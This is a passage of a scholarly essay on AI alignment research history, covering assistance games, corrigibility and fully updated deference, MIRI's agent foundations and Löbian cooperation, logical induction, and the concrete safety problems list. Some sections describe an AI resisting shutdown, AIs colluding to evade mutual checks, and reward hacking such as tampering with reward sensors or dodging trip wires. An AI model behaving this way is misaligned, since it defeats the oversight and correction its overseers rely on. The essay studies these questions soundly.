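For years, assistance games were too hard to compute except in tiny examples. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) reduced the complexity by an exponential factor, but typical games still had fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than 10^400 possible goals, in which a person builds a house in a version of Minecraft and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. Both gain a point for each correct block and lose one for each wrong block.

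A standard reinforcement learning method hardly worked. Early in training, most of the blocks the assistant placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues instead trained a network to predict both the hidden plan and the person's next action, and used these predictions to search for helpful moves.

Training the assistant also required a simulated person. Two models that assumed nearly optimal behaviour finished 79% and 82% of a house within three minutes, while real people finished 25%. A model that combined planning with imitation of five recorded players finished 26%. With this simulated builder, the assistant reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179 and built about 26% of the house itself. An assistant that imitated a human expert reduced the builder's actions only to 241.

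Human participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for a human expert. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. When someone broke one misplaced block, it often removed the others. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare it with full training from human feedback, which they considered hard to apply to this game.

This is progress on the computation, but the experiment avoids the Armstrong–Mindermann problem. The researchers gave each player a plan to build, so they knew the goal and could learn the planner from the player's actions. Nobody can assign the goals for a person's whole life in this way. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest extending the method to chatbots by having a language model play a user with a written task. The goal would again be known in training, and what the chatbot learned about real users would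 depend on how closely the simulated users resembled them.

### Whether an AI that has finished learning would defer

Russell hoped that assistance games would also make an AI corrigible, meaning it would accept correction or shutdown. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) describes the basic argument that an AI uncertain about a person's preferences has a reason to defer to that person's judgement.

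For example, an AI might give its plan a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it asks the person first, and the person stops the plan only when it is bad, the average is 6. If the AI is instead 99.9% sure that the plan is good, acting is worth 9.98 and asking is worth 9.99, a difference of only 0.01. If the person also judges wrongly 5% of the time, asking is worth only 9.49, and the AI does better by acting without asking.

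MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) relays a short exchange about it between Yudkowsky and Russell. Yudkowsky argued that the AI would do better to resist being switched off, learn everything useful about people's preferences, and then act on what it has learned. It doesn't have to become certain first, because it has no reason to defer once it expects no more useful evidence. It can also foresee that moment and protect itself in advance.

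Russell replied that the AI would become certain of a terrible goal only if its designers had given the true one a probability of zero. If it started with a broad enough range of possible goals, it would stay cautious and ask permission. He also said that an AI whose final estimate of the goal was slightly off might still give people 99.9% of what they could have had, far more than they could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky thought that any learning rule anyone could currently state would end up far from human values. Even a perfect rule, he said, would produce an AI that acts well without supervision but does not let people switch it off.

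Astral Codex Ten identifies the central question as whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem partly supports Yudkowsky here. An AI with a wrong planner built in can become more confident in a wrong goal with every observation, like the model that watches the woman buy painkillers. Russell's answer requires the AI to consider a broad range of planners as well as goals, but then behaviour alone will never narrow the range to one. The AI still needs some reason to trust people who try to switch it off. If it took seriously the possibility that people act against their own goals, it would treat the attempt as evidence that they want it to keep running.

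### Whether preferences are the right target

All these methods assume people have something like a reward function. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that being uncertain which utility function a person has is different from being uncertain whether she has one. If some of her values can't be measured on a common scale, there is no true function for an assistance game to estimate.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) raise a broader objection. They argue that the four claims of what they call the "preferentist" approach do not hold as general principles: that people roughly maximise the satisfaction of their preferences, that rational agents maximise expected utility, that an AI aligned with one person should satisfy that person's preferences, and that an AI aligned with many should satisfy their combined preferences. In their view, people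 construct preferences from reasons and values, often while deciding, so preferences change with context and can conflict. They accept reward learning for narrow tasks in which people are willing to weigh everything on one scale.

They would instead align an AI with the standards appropriate to its social role, such as that of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate those standards. For example, a good pharmacist tells the woman that the two packets contain the same ingredient and then sells her the one she asks for, without needing to know which of the three explanations is true.

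This seems right for many everyday uses, and it avoids some guesswork, but the pharmacist still has to infer what the customer would want to know. Standards for pharmacists also developed over a long time, among people of roughly equal ability. Nobody has comparable experience with an assistant far more capable than the people it serves, which is the case friendly AI is about.

### Psychology, philosophy or engineering

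Once someone specifies the planner, recovering the reward function is well-posed enough for theorems and experiments, even if they show that several reward functions fit the data. Specifying the planner is harder, and some of that work is ordinary psychology. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025), for instance, includes limited attention in its model of how people plan. An experimenter could likewise test whether the woman thinks the more expensive pill is stronger.

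Psychologists can't decide by measurement alone which departures from a theory of rationality are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann cite Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's study of the Allais paradox, in which many people's choices between gambles break the rules of expected utility. Participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An AI that learns from people who changed their minds must choose between their first and second answers, which is close to the old problem of value extrapolation.

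Designers can sometimes make that choice by testing what works. In Minecraft, they can count correct blocks, and in a shop, they can have the AI explain the difference and let the customer decide. They have no similar count for how a person should live, and letting people decide for themselves works only as long as they can understand the decision.

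## The mathematical route: self-trust, logical uncertainty and what the results were worth

An AI that has learned good goals from people still has to keep them when it rewrites its own program, and more data about people won't show whether it will do so. MIRI treated this as one of several mathematical questions about how an ideal agent would reason and decide if it were part of the world it was reasoning about. Researchers now call this subject agent foundations.

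### The 2014 agenda

Soares and Fallenstein began with three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, making sure it lets people correct their mistakes, and specifying good goals. They divided these into six topics. The first four in the table belong to the first challenge, which had the most questions researchers could work on at the time.

| Topic | An open question in 2014 |
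|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | Which parts of an AI's model of the world are the things its goal mentions? |
| Decision theory | What would have happened if a program had done something that it never does? |
| Logical uncertainty | How confident should a reasoner be in a mathematical claim it has not proved? |
| Vingean reflection | How can an agent judge a successor more intelligent than itself? |
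| Error-tolerant design | How can an agent accept a shutdown without trying to cause or prevent one? |
| Value specification | How can a system notice what its training examples leave out? |

They labelled nearly all their questions "technical problems". The exception, which they called a philosophical problem, was what one ought to do when uncertain what one ought to do.

In a 2015 post, MIRI said it found such problems by asking what it still could not solve if the challenge were far simpler. It then kept the problems that were tractable, uncrowded and critical, much the same criteria as in the agenda.

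For example, suppose you have a computer the size of Jupiter and want it to make as much diamond as possible. MIRI could have written a brute-force program for a different task, in which an indestructible box shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. Much like Solomonoff's predictor, the program would weigh up possible explanations of the box. It would then give the answers that they predicted would score highest, without ever looking inside an explanation. (If the box were breakable, the best plan would probably be to open it and change the score.)

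The program would receive no outside score for diamond. It would have to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and keep track of them when the model changed, which was already a problem on Muehlhauser's 2011 list. Nobody knew how to write such a program, even assuming unlimited computing power.

One reader objected that modern machine learning resembles computer graphics, in which programmers pile up approximations and test them, more than a field with exact answers. Soares replied that he didn't expect exact answers either. He added that people could have said the same about the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from many hand-written rules, until Pearl and others worked out how to represent uncertain knowledge in graphs. The reader thought this overstated the effect of Pearl's theory, because hand-built systems had continued to dominate robotics, vision and speech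 for decades, until neural networks replaced most of them.

Another reader suspected that assuming unlimited computing power had created part of the problem. A real AI would use many partial models and switch between them as needed, so it might never have one "true" model from which carbon atoms could vanish.

Soares imagined asking a programmer from the future how an AI comes to model the world. He expected an explanation, but wondered whether his critic expected to hear that the AI was just a big neural network that had trained for a long time. A developer in 2026 would say something close to that. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes that even the engineers who design AI systems often can't follow the systems' thinking, except by reading the text the systems produce while they reason. The critic was right that people could build capable AI without the missing theory. MIRI had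 never denied this, but worried that such an AI would be dangerous.

### Why an agent cannot fully trust its equal

LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls an agent "tiling" if it builds a slightly better version of itself, which then does the same. The first agent has to judge whether later ones will keep its goals without working out everything they will do, because if it could do that, they wouldn't be more intelligent than it is. According to Soares and Fallenstein, existing methods might verify that a military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but not that an AI acting as a general will run a whole war well.

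A long series of changes also requires very high confidence in each one. If each of 1,000 rewrites independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving the agent's goals, the chance that all of them do is only about 37%. MIRI therefore began with the strictest case, an agent that acts only on proofs.

Let S be a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Proofs can be encoded as numbers, so S can express the statement "S has a proof of φ", written □φ. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb published a theorem about such statements:

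If S proves □φ → φ, then S proves φ.

The first part means that S proves "if φ is provable in S, then φ is true". By the theorem, S proves this only when it can also prove φ itself, so it lacks even this seemingly modest kind of self-trust for any statement it can't prove.

A short argument derives this from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which says that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

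1. Suppose S proves □φ → φ. If we add "φ is false" to the axioms of S, the enlarged system proves that S has no proof of φ.
2. If S has no proof of φ, then adding "φ is false" to S creates no contradiction. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
3. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent. Since "φ is false" contradicts the axioms of S, S proves φ.

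Now suppose an agent wants to build a successor that also uses S. The successor will take an action only if it finds a proof in S that the action is safe. The agent can easily show that if the successor takes action *a*, then S has a proof that *a* is safe. To conclude that *a* really is safe, it also needs

□(*a* is safe) → *a* is safe

By Löb's theorem, S proves this only if S already proves that *a* is safe. So in general the agent can't approve the successor by reasoning that the two use the same sound methods, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle. The agent would have to check the successor's possible actions one at a time, which this reasoning was meant to avoid.

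The agent could instead use a stronger system, with an extra axiom that whatever S proves is true, and then approve a successor that uses S. But the successor lacks the extra axiom, so it faces the same obstacle when building its own successor. An agent that starts with ten such axioms, each stating that whatever the system below it proves is true, can approve ten generations of successors, each weaker than the last.

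Giving an agent more self-trust creates the opposite problem. Suppose an agent wants a button to be pressed and doesn't mind on which day. It can press the button now or leave it to tomorrow's version of itself, which has the same goal and has its complete trust. If every version leaves it to the next, the button is never pressed.

Soares and Fallenstein reported partial solutions for toy models and noted that many of the same difficulties reappear in early systems that use probabilities. The obstacle is a theorem, but its importance for friendly AI is less certain because the AIs that people actually build act without proofs. Soares and Fallenstein replied that engineers already use formal logic where failure would be very harmful, as in autopilot software, and that an AI might do the same before it changed itself. This is a reasonable guess about a careful AI, but a developer might also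 keep the learning part fixed, leaving the AI fewer such changes to approve.

### Programs that cooperate by proof

Löb's theorem also has a more welcome consequence, which concerns the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, so standard game theory predicts that both will defect.

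In the 1960s the game theorist Anatol Rapoport argued that two players in a prisoner's dilemma who know each other to be rational should cooperate. Because they are in the same situation and will reason alike, each can expect the other to make the same choice, and both do better if they cooperate than if they defect. Douglas Hofstadter later called this "superrationality". Most decision theorists were unconvinced, because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. Soares and Fallenstein considered a program that plays against a perfect copy of itself. The two can't act differently, yet ordinary causal reasoning treats the copy's choice as fixed and so leads the program to defect. The right choice is even harder to work out if the copy is written in another programming language, or does the same thing only 98% of the time.

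The problem can be stated exactly if the players are programs that read each other's code before they choose. In the 1980s two researchers separately described a program, now called CliqueBot, that cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. No opponent can exploit it, but it defects against a program that differs by even a single space.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and otherwise defects. When two FairBots play each other, the outcome is less obvious, because each one's move depends on what it can prove about the other's. Mutual defection seems as consistent as mutual cooperation.

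Let A mean that the first FairBot cooperates and B that the second does. If there is a proof of A, the second FairBot will find it and cooperate, so □A → B. Likewise, □B → A. A proof of "A and B" would contain proofs of both, so

□(A and B) → (A and B)

This is the condition in Löb's theorem, and Peano arithmetic proves it from the programs' code. Peano arithmetic therefore proves that both FairBots cooperate, and each finds the proof it needs. The programs can be in different languages and can even use somewhat different axioms. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft.

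FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely get 3 points by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which, before cooperating, also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The table gives the points that each program on the left earns.

| | Always cooperates | Always defects | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
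|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot's second proof needs an extra axiom stating that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a program that always defects because Peano arithmetic has no proof that such a program cooperates. An inconsistent system would prove everything, including that the program cooperates, so PrudentBot needs the axiom to prove that FairBot defects. If PrudentBot used plain Peano arithmetic for both searches, it would no longer cooperate with itself.

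Barasz and colleagues presented this as a formal version of superrationality, but whether the programs cooperate depends on what they try to prove. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) compares a FairBot that checks only proofs up to a fixed length with its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. The names "cooperate" and "defect" have symmetric roles in the proof system, so swapping them throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Since two FairBots cooperate when the limit is large, two CupodBots must defect, even though each cooperates by default.

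The same swap answered a published open question about what happens when FairBot plays CupodBot. The two programs' searches are mirror images, so either both succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that CupodBot cooperates when it in fact defects, which is impossible if the proof system proves only truths. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

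### From ideal programs to real ones

Barasz and colleagues worked with programs that can search through proofs without limit. They said the results would carry over to programs with limited searches, because logicians already knew versions of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Extending the results took more work than this remark suggests. Andrew Critch proved such a version in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016). His theorem implies that two FairBots with limited searches defect if the limit is too small for any useful proof but cooperate if it is large enough.

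Ten years later, the language model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof while checking a list of open problems for Levine. Critch corrected one of the theorem's assumptions in July 2026, and Duclaux and colleagues have proved a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Nobody has worked out how large the limit must be for a particular proof system. Levine lists this as an open problem because, without a number, the theorem shows only that cooperation is possible, not how much searching a programmer must allow.

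Programs can also cooperate without proofs, by running their opponent's code and copying what it does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so each has to act without simulating some of the time. If each cooperates without simulating 5% of the time, the chain of simulations ends after 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates, and all the earlier ones copy it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer worked out in 2025 which outcomes such programs can sustain. Levine reports that supporters of simulation consider it more robust than the Löbian method.

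Other researchers have taken up the result. For instance, *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the FairBot proof in an appendix. But AIs that can rely on each other aren't necessarily good for people. Duclaux and colleagues are interested in safety methods in which one AI checks another. If each AI would gain by reporting the other, but both would do better if neither did, then "cooperation" means both keep quiet. Duclaux and colleagues point to reports on the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, in which some of OpenAI's agents ended their own runs to get information for others.

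Duclaux and colleagues therefore studied programs that have only partial information about each other. They proved that transparency makes no difference to the stable outcomes if each program can change what it does without changing what the other sees. For example, an AI that sees only how another AI behaved in certain tests can't rely on that AI outside those tests. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more transparency led to more cooperation. So designers who want AIs to check each other may have to limit what the AIs can learn about one another, but would let them learn more if the goal is for them to keep agreements.

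### Prices for unproved statements

FairBot either finds a proof or doesn't, but a reasoner with limited time usually has to act before it has one. Ordinary probability theory gives such a reasoner little help, because it assumes that reasoners know every consequence of what they believe. Soares and Fallenstein imagined a box with a complicated machine inside that sends a ball out of one of two chutes. Probability theory covers a person who doesn't know which machine is in the box, but not someone who knows the machine exactly and hasn't had time to work out what it will do.

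One goal of the 2014 agenda was to find a good starting distribution of probabilities over logical statements, one that a limited reasoner could approximate. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined an attractive one in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski showed that no computer could approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that it wasn't clear which properties the distribution should have, or which were possible.

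Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI proposed an answer in 2016 called logical induction. It uses a hypothetical market with a share for every mathematical statement. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, so its price works as a probability. Every day the market sets new prices, while a slow process keeps proving theorems. The market is a logical inductor if no trader who uses a reasonably fast (polynomial-time) strategy and risks only a limited amount can make an unlimited profit.

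This condition has many consequences. For example, suppose a program outputs an even number for every input, and each case takes a year to prove. If the market kept pricing each case at 60 cents, a trader who had spotted the pattern could buy one share, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy the next. The trader would gain 40 cents each time, without end, and never risk more than 60 cents. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach $1, even for cases nobody has proved yet.

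Prices must also become consistent with one another. If a statement and its negation together cost 90 cents day after day, a trader could keep buying both at a profit. One of the two must be true, so each pair is worth $1 even if no one proves which.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can meet this condition. Their program lists more and more traders as the days pass, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which the traders together can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. They also proved that a logical inductor comes to trust its own future prices. Roughly, if it learned that a statement would cost more than 80 cents next year, it would value the statement at 80 cents or more now. This avoids the Löbian obstacle because the inductor can trust its future self without having to be certain.

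The program is far too slow for practical use, because every day it has to search through an enormous number of possible prices. Its guarantees also concern only the long run. The trader that detects a useful pattern may be very far down the list, and the prices can be badly wrong until that trader is included. Logical induction can at least run on a computer, unlike Solomonoff's method of prediction.

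### Whether the pieces fitted together

Logical induction gives an agent a way to form beliefs, but the agent also has to choose what to do. Suppose it uses the market to predict what would happen if it pressed a button. Traders can bet on this, but the bets are called off if the agent doesn't press the button. If the price implies that pressing it would be a disaster, the agent won't press it, so no bet is ever settled, and a trader who knows that the button is harmless can't make money by correcting the price. The agent may therefore avoid a harmless button forever.

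This is the agenda's decision theory problem again, since the agent needs to know what would happen if it took an action that it doesn't take. A good answer to one of the six topics has not answered a related one. The same is true of the obstacle to self-trust. A logical inductor trusts its later beliefs, but an agent that rewrites itself also has to know how its successor will act on those beliefs and whether the successor will have the same goals.

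In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, asked outside academics and its own advisers to assess MIRI's papers. It gave MIRI $500,000 but had strong reservations about the research, which it compared with what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The review did not cover logical induction. In 2017 a respected machine learning researcher judged that result very favourably, and Open Philanthropy cited this judgement when it gave MIRI a further $3.75 million over three years.

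Daniel Dewey, who worked at Open Philanthropy, wrote in 2017 that the first very capable AIs might well come from machine learning, and that he wasn't convinced a theory of ideal reasoning would apply to them. He saw more promise in training AIs to reason and act in ways that people would approve of.

Dewey's forecast about machine learning has held up well. But MIRI had answered part of the criticism in its 2015 post, where it argued that such theories are meant to find the right concepts and that nobody needs to run the resulting algorithms. The program that beat the world chess champion did not search the whole game, but its makers knew they were approximating a full search. MIRI also compared its work with probability theory, which was full of paradoxes until Andrey Kolmogorov gave it firm foundations. AI researchers now use it constantly, although nobody builds a perfect probabilistic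 reasoner. In 2018 MIRI called this aim "deconfusion", which means making it possible to think about a subject without talking nonsense.

The defence is plausible, but it makes the research hard to judge. Chess programmers could see their programs winning more games, whereas a theory of ideal reasoning could take decades to affect how anyone builds an AI, and until then it is hard to tell whether the theory is useful. The research can fairly be judged by whether people who build or check AI systems come to rely on its concepts. Duclaux and colleagues' work on collusion, twelve years after the FairBot paper, is a modest example.

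MIRI's statements became steadily less hopeful. In 2018 it announced new lines of research, begun in 2017, and said it would keep most of the results private. In 2020 it reported that this work had largely failed and that it was looking for other approaches. At the start of 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe, and it put policy and public communication first. These statements are weak evidence about the 2014 agenda, because the private research was separate and MIRI's view also depended on how fast AI was improving. But MIRI would hardly have changed its main activity if it still expected its list of problems to lead to a friendly AI in time.

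### Newer results on world-models and explanations

Other researchers have made progress on understanding what an AI's model of the world contains, which is the question behind the diamond example. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that anyone who knows an agent's goal can work out a model of cause and effect from its choices, provided the agent does well under many different conditions.

Suppose an agent that wants to cure patients chooses between two treatments. It believes that the first cures 90% of patients with a hidden trait and 20% of the others, while the second cures half of everyone. An experimenter sets the share *x* of patients with the trait and tells the agent what it is. The first treatment becomes the better choice when 0.2 + 0.7*x* is greater than 0.5, so the agent switches when *x* reaches 3/7, or about 43%. An observer who sees the switch learns one equation that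 the agent's beliefs must satisfy. Many such experiments give enough equations to recover the whole model, apart from rare coincidences. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than the best, the recovered model is slightly wrong.

Richens, Everitt and David Abel later proved a similar result for agents that can pursue long chains of goals. Even if the agent usually fails, the error in the recovered model shrinks with the square root of the chain's length, so a chain four times as long halves the error. Levine notes that nobody has yet shown how many experiments the first method needs when the observer sees only individual choices, not their exact probabilities.

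These theorems are about the model that an agent's behaviour implies, and don't show where in the machine the model is or what concepts it uses. MIRI's diamond-maker would need to find "carbon" inside its own model. John Wentworth and David Lorell have given conditions under which two models that make the same predictions must have concepts that translate into one another. If such conditions held for "diamond" or "person", an AI could change its model and still find the things its goal refers to. Their theorem doesn't show which of the concepts people care about meet the conditions.

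The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, asked in 2025 when an orderly pattern must have an explanation. It considered reversible circuits that turn 3*n* bits into another 3*n* bits. If *n* is 10, about a million inputs end in *n* zeros. A typical random circuit would turn about one in 1,024 of these, or about a thousand, into outputs that also end in ten zeros. If each output were an independent draw, the chance of getting none would be about 1 in 10^445. A circuit that produces none presumably has some structure that explains why.

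The centre's "no-coincidence" conjecture is that a fast program can check such explanations. For every circuit with this property, the program must accept some reasonably short piece of advice. For at least 99% of random circuits, it must reject all advice. The conjecture matters because the explanation doesn't have to be a proof, and a trained neural network may be far too complicated for anyone to prove much about it. If the conjecture is false, some circuits behave in a strikingly regular way for reasons that nobody could check efficiently, and the same might be true of an AI that has so far done nothing harmful.

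## Lists written for machine learning researchers, 2013 to 2026

MIRI's theorems were about ideal agents, while most people who build AI work on programs that learn from data. On 27 October 2013, five people met to discuss MIRI's strategy, including whether people who build learning programs could take on parts of friendly AI. Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser argued MIRI's side. The others were Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell; Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford; and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. MIRI published an edited transcript.

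### Whether safety can be added late

Yudkowsky had little hope of handing results to a project that was about to finish a dangerous AI. He thought its builders would have to work with safety in mind from the start. Muehlhauser compared this with autopilot software, which engineers design differently than they would if it only had to work. He expected the fastest route to general AI to be a "massive kluge" of machine learning and other narrow methods.

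Yudkowsky wanted special methods for only some parts of a friendly AI. He was happy to include a statistical vision program, provided that people understood the algorithm and it only formed beliefs. Parts that choose actions worried him more, and parts that decide how the system rewrites itself worried him most, because an error there could permanently change the system's goals. He thought people might reuse good components from a system built without regard to safety, but doubted that they could make the finished system friendly.

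Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people had done on safety, the later in development they could add it. Building it in from the beginning would need the least research but would require persuading many more developers. Amodei asked at what level of a system its designers had to start thinking about its overall goals, and why that should be the lowest level.

If Steinhardt was right, one group could develop safety methods while others built the AI. Yudkowsky's view implied that much less of the safety work could be done separately. He expected about 10% of the work to be specifying the goal, and the other 90% to be building the rest of the AI so that the goal kept working as the AI improved itself.

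### What a thousand successful tests show

Steinhardt suspected that Yudkowsky did not trust statistical guarantees at all. Yudkowsky replied that he trusted their literal meaning. For example, if 1,000 independent trials from the same source all succeed, he would accept that the next has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing.

A short argument supports a figure of about that size. If 1,001 trials all come from the same distribution and exactly one fails, the failure is equally likely to be in any position, so it has a 1 in 1,001 chance of coming last. If two or more fail, the first 1,000 can't all be successes. So before testing starts, the chance of seeing 1,000 successes and then a failure is at most 1 in 1,001, however unreliable the system is.

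Passing 1,000 tests in a row shows only, with 95% confidence, that a system's failure rate is below about 0.3%, because a system that fails 0.3% of the time still has about a 5% chance of passing them all. Yudkowsky wanted something like a 99.99999% chance of success. Showing that with the same confidence by testing alone would take about 30 million tests without a failure.

The argument also holds only if the last trial is like the others. An AI might do well in every test but always fail when it has a chance to copy itself to another computer. If that chance never comes up in testing, even a million successful tests won't reveal the failure. If it comes up in a fifth of the situations the AI meets in use, the AI will fail a fifth of the time. Yudkowsky thought that becoming superintelligent would change many such conditions at once, including some that nobody had been able to vary before.

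His example was an AI whose goal is to make people smile. At first it can only do this by making them happy, so 10,000 tests go well. Later it learns to manufacture smiling faces directly and fills the world with them.

Steinhardt called this an extraordinarily dysfunctional AI. To make people smile, it would need a detailed model of people, and he and Amodei found it odd that a system with such a model would have so crude a goal. Steinhardt added that the world changes all the time, and a system that couldn't cope with change would break down long before it was dangerous. Amodei thought that many potentially world-ending AIs might likewise make fatal mistakes about the world first, so being safe and working properly would tend to go together.

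Yudkowsky answered that his imagined AI makes no mistake about the world. It knows the difference between a happy person and a picture of one, but the programmers have misunderstood its goal. He said that a safe AI has to work, but that an AI can also work without being safe. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which the AI can notice and correct, but nothing comparable happens if a tenth of its values are wrong.

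On this point Yudkowsky seems right, and Steinhardt accepted that information about the world can't by itself tell an AI what to value. But Steinhardt's argument also affects whether people would get any warning, because if the same weakness exists in less capable systems, it should cause smaller accidents first. Yudkowsky said he did not expect AI disasters of gradually increasing size that people could plot on a chart, and that he would be much more optimistic if he did.

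Amodei thought the disagreement depended on transparency, meaning how easily people can see what an AI is doing internally. Yudkowsky agreed that if friendly AI proved much easier than he expected, transparency would be the reason. MIRI (2014) later published a summary of a dozen disagreements, and the participants had trouble agreeing even on how to phrase some of them.

### Who has to make a problem precise

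Amodei advised MIRI to describe its problems in plain English and explain why they mattered. He thought academics could formalize a problem themselves once they understood it. Yudkowsky thought this rarely happened. In his experience, he had to solve between 50% and 80% of a problem before anyone outside MIRI could work on it.

He also admitted that the Löbian obstacle, the limit on self-trust that MIRI was studying, might turn out not to be an obstacle to AI at all. He valued it because it was a precise question about self-reference that other people could start working on, and such questions were very hard to find. A problem can therefore belong on a list because it is well-posed, even if nobody is sure that friendly AI requires solving it.

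Near the end, Yudkowsky tried to give Steinhardt the new problem of designing an agent that rewrites itself but keeps its own shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested running any program under a rule that checks an input every thousand steps and stops the program if the input is 1. Yudkowsky objected that the rule was part of the computer rather than the agent, so the agent would build itself another computer without it. Steinhardt then proposed an agent that scores as highly as it can while always keeping the button, but that agent could still prevent anyone from pressing the button by holding a hand in front of it.

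Steinhardt agreed that this was a harder problem. He thought it depended on others, such as how an AI can reason sensibly about an environment it is part of, and said he would start with one of those.

Both of his versions were precise, and he could probably have solved them, but each left out the difficulty Yudkowsky cared about. A capable outsider could start from a description in English, but it took someone who already knew what the problem was to reject the wrong formal versions.

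### From software errors to five concrete problems

In January 2014 Steinhardt told Muehlhauser that he would present the subject by talking about badly engineered systems, pointing out that people rely more and more on autonomous ones, and asking how to avoid unacceptable software errors. According to a summary by MIRI (2014), Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along these lines, but some people weren't excited by the approach.

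Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, took a similar approach a year later. They divided robustness into four areas:

- verification, or proving that a system has the properties its designers specified
- validity, or making sure that a system with those properties doesn't do something else that is harmful
- security against deliberate manipulation
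- control, or keeping the ability to correct a system once it is running

A proof about an AI shows that if its environment meets certain assumptions, its behaviour will meet certain requirements. The AI can still behave badly if the assumptions are false or people chose the wrong requirements. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to collect as much dirt as possible can empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. No proof can rule out this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "beneficial" to check the requirements against. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark also noted that statistical guarantees for learning systems mostly assume independent data from one source, and even then often need impractically large samples.

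Amodei and Steinhardt then wrote a list, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), with four researchers from Google, OpenAI and Berkeley. They deliberately avoided superintelligence because they thought it could lead to speculative and imprecise discussion. They wrote about accidents, in which a designer has a task in mind but the resulting system does something harmful and unexpected. Their running example is an office-cleaning robot.

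| Problem | How the cleaning robot could go wrong | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is quicker | The goal leaves something out |
| Reward hacking | It covers its camera so that it sees no mess | The goal has a loophole |
| Scalable oversight | It throws away a phone because nobody had time to check | The true goal is too expensive to evaluate often |
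| Safe exploration | It tries a wet mop on an electrical socket | It learns by doing something irreversible |
| Distribution shift | It cleans a factory the way it learned to clean an office | Its training did not cover the new setting |

The list is a fair test of the advice Amodei gave in 2013, because it states its problems in English and leaves readers to formalize them. It also suggests experiments. To study side effects, a researcher could have an agent move a block past many vases, change the layout each time, and see whether the agent avoids the vases without being told to. The result is easy to check, even though "harmful side effect" has no exact definition.

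It is hard to define exactly which changes a robot should avoid making. If designers penalise a robot for any difference between the room now and the room at the start, it has a reason to stop other people from changing the room. They could instead compare the room with what it would have been like if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always harmless. A robot that suddenly stops moving while carrying a heavy box may drop it.

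Designers could also penalise influence, measured by how precisely an agent's actions control its surroundings. By this measure, a switch that cuts off power to a million houses counts as only one bit of influence, because it is either on or off. A robot penalised for influence may also break a vase now to remove the option of breaking it later.

Amodei and colleagues argued that cases of reward hacking have common causes and are not just individual designers' mistakes. One cause is that designers often reward something that normally goes with success. An office cleaning robot uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if the designers reward it for using bleach, it can pour the bleach down the drain. Another cause is that a large system has more places for a loophole. A third is that some physical device has to calculate the reward, and the agent might tamper with it.

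They suggested nearly a dozen partial defences, including limits on the maximum reward, combinations of several rewards, and "trip wires", which are weaknesses that designers plant and watch. They noted problems with most of these. For instance, a capable enough agent might recognise a trip wire and do something less obvious instead. They thought a full solution would be very difficult.

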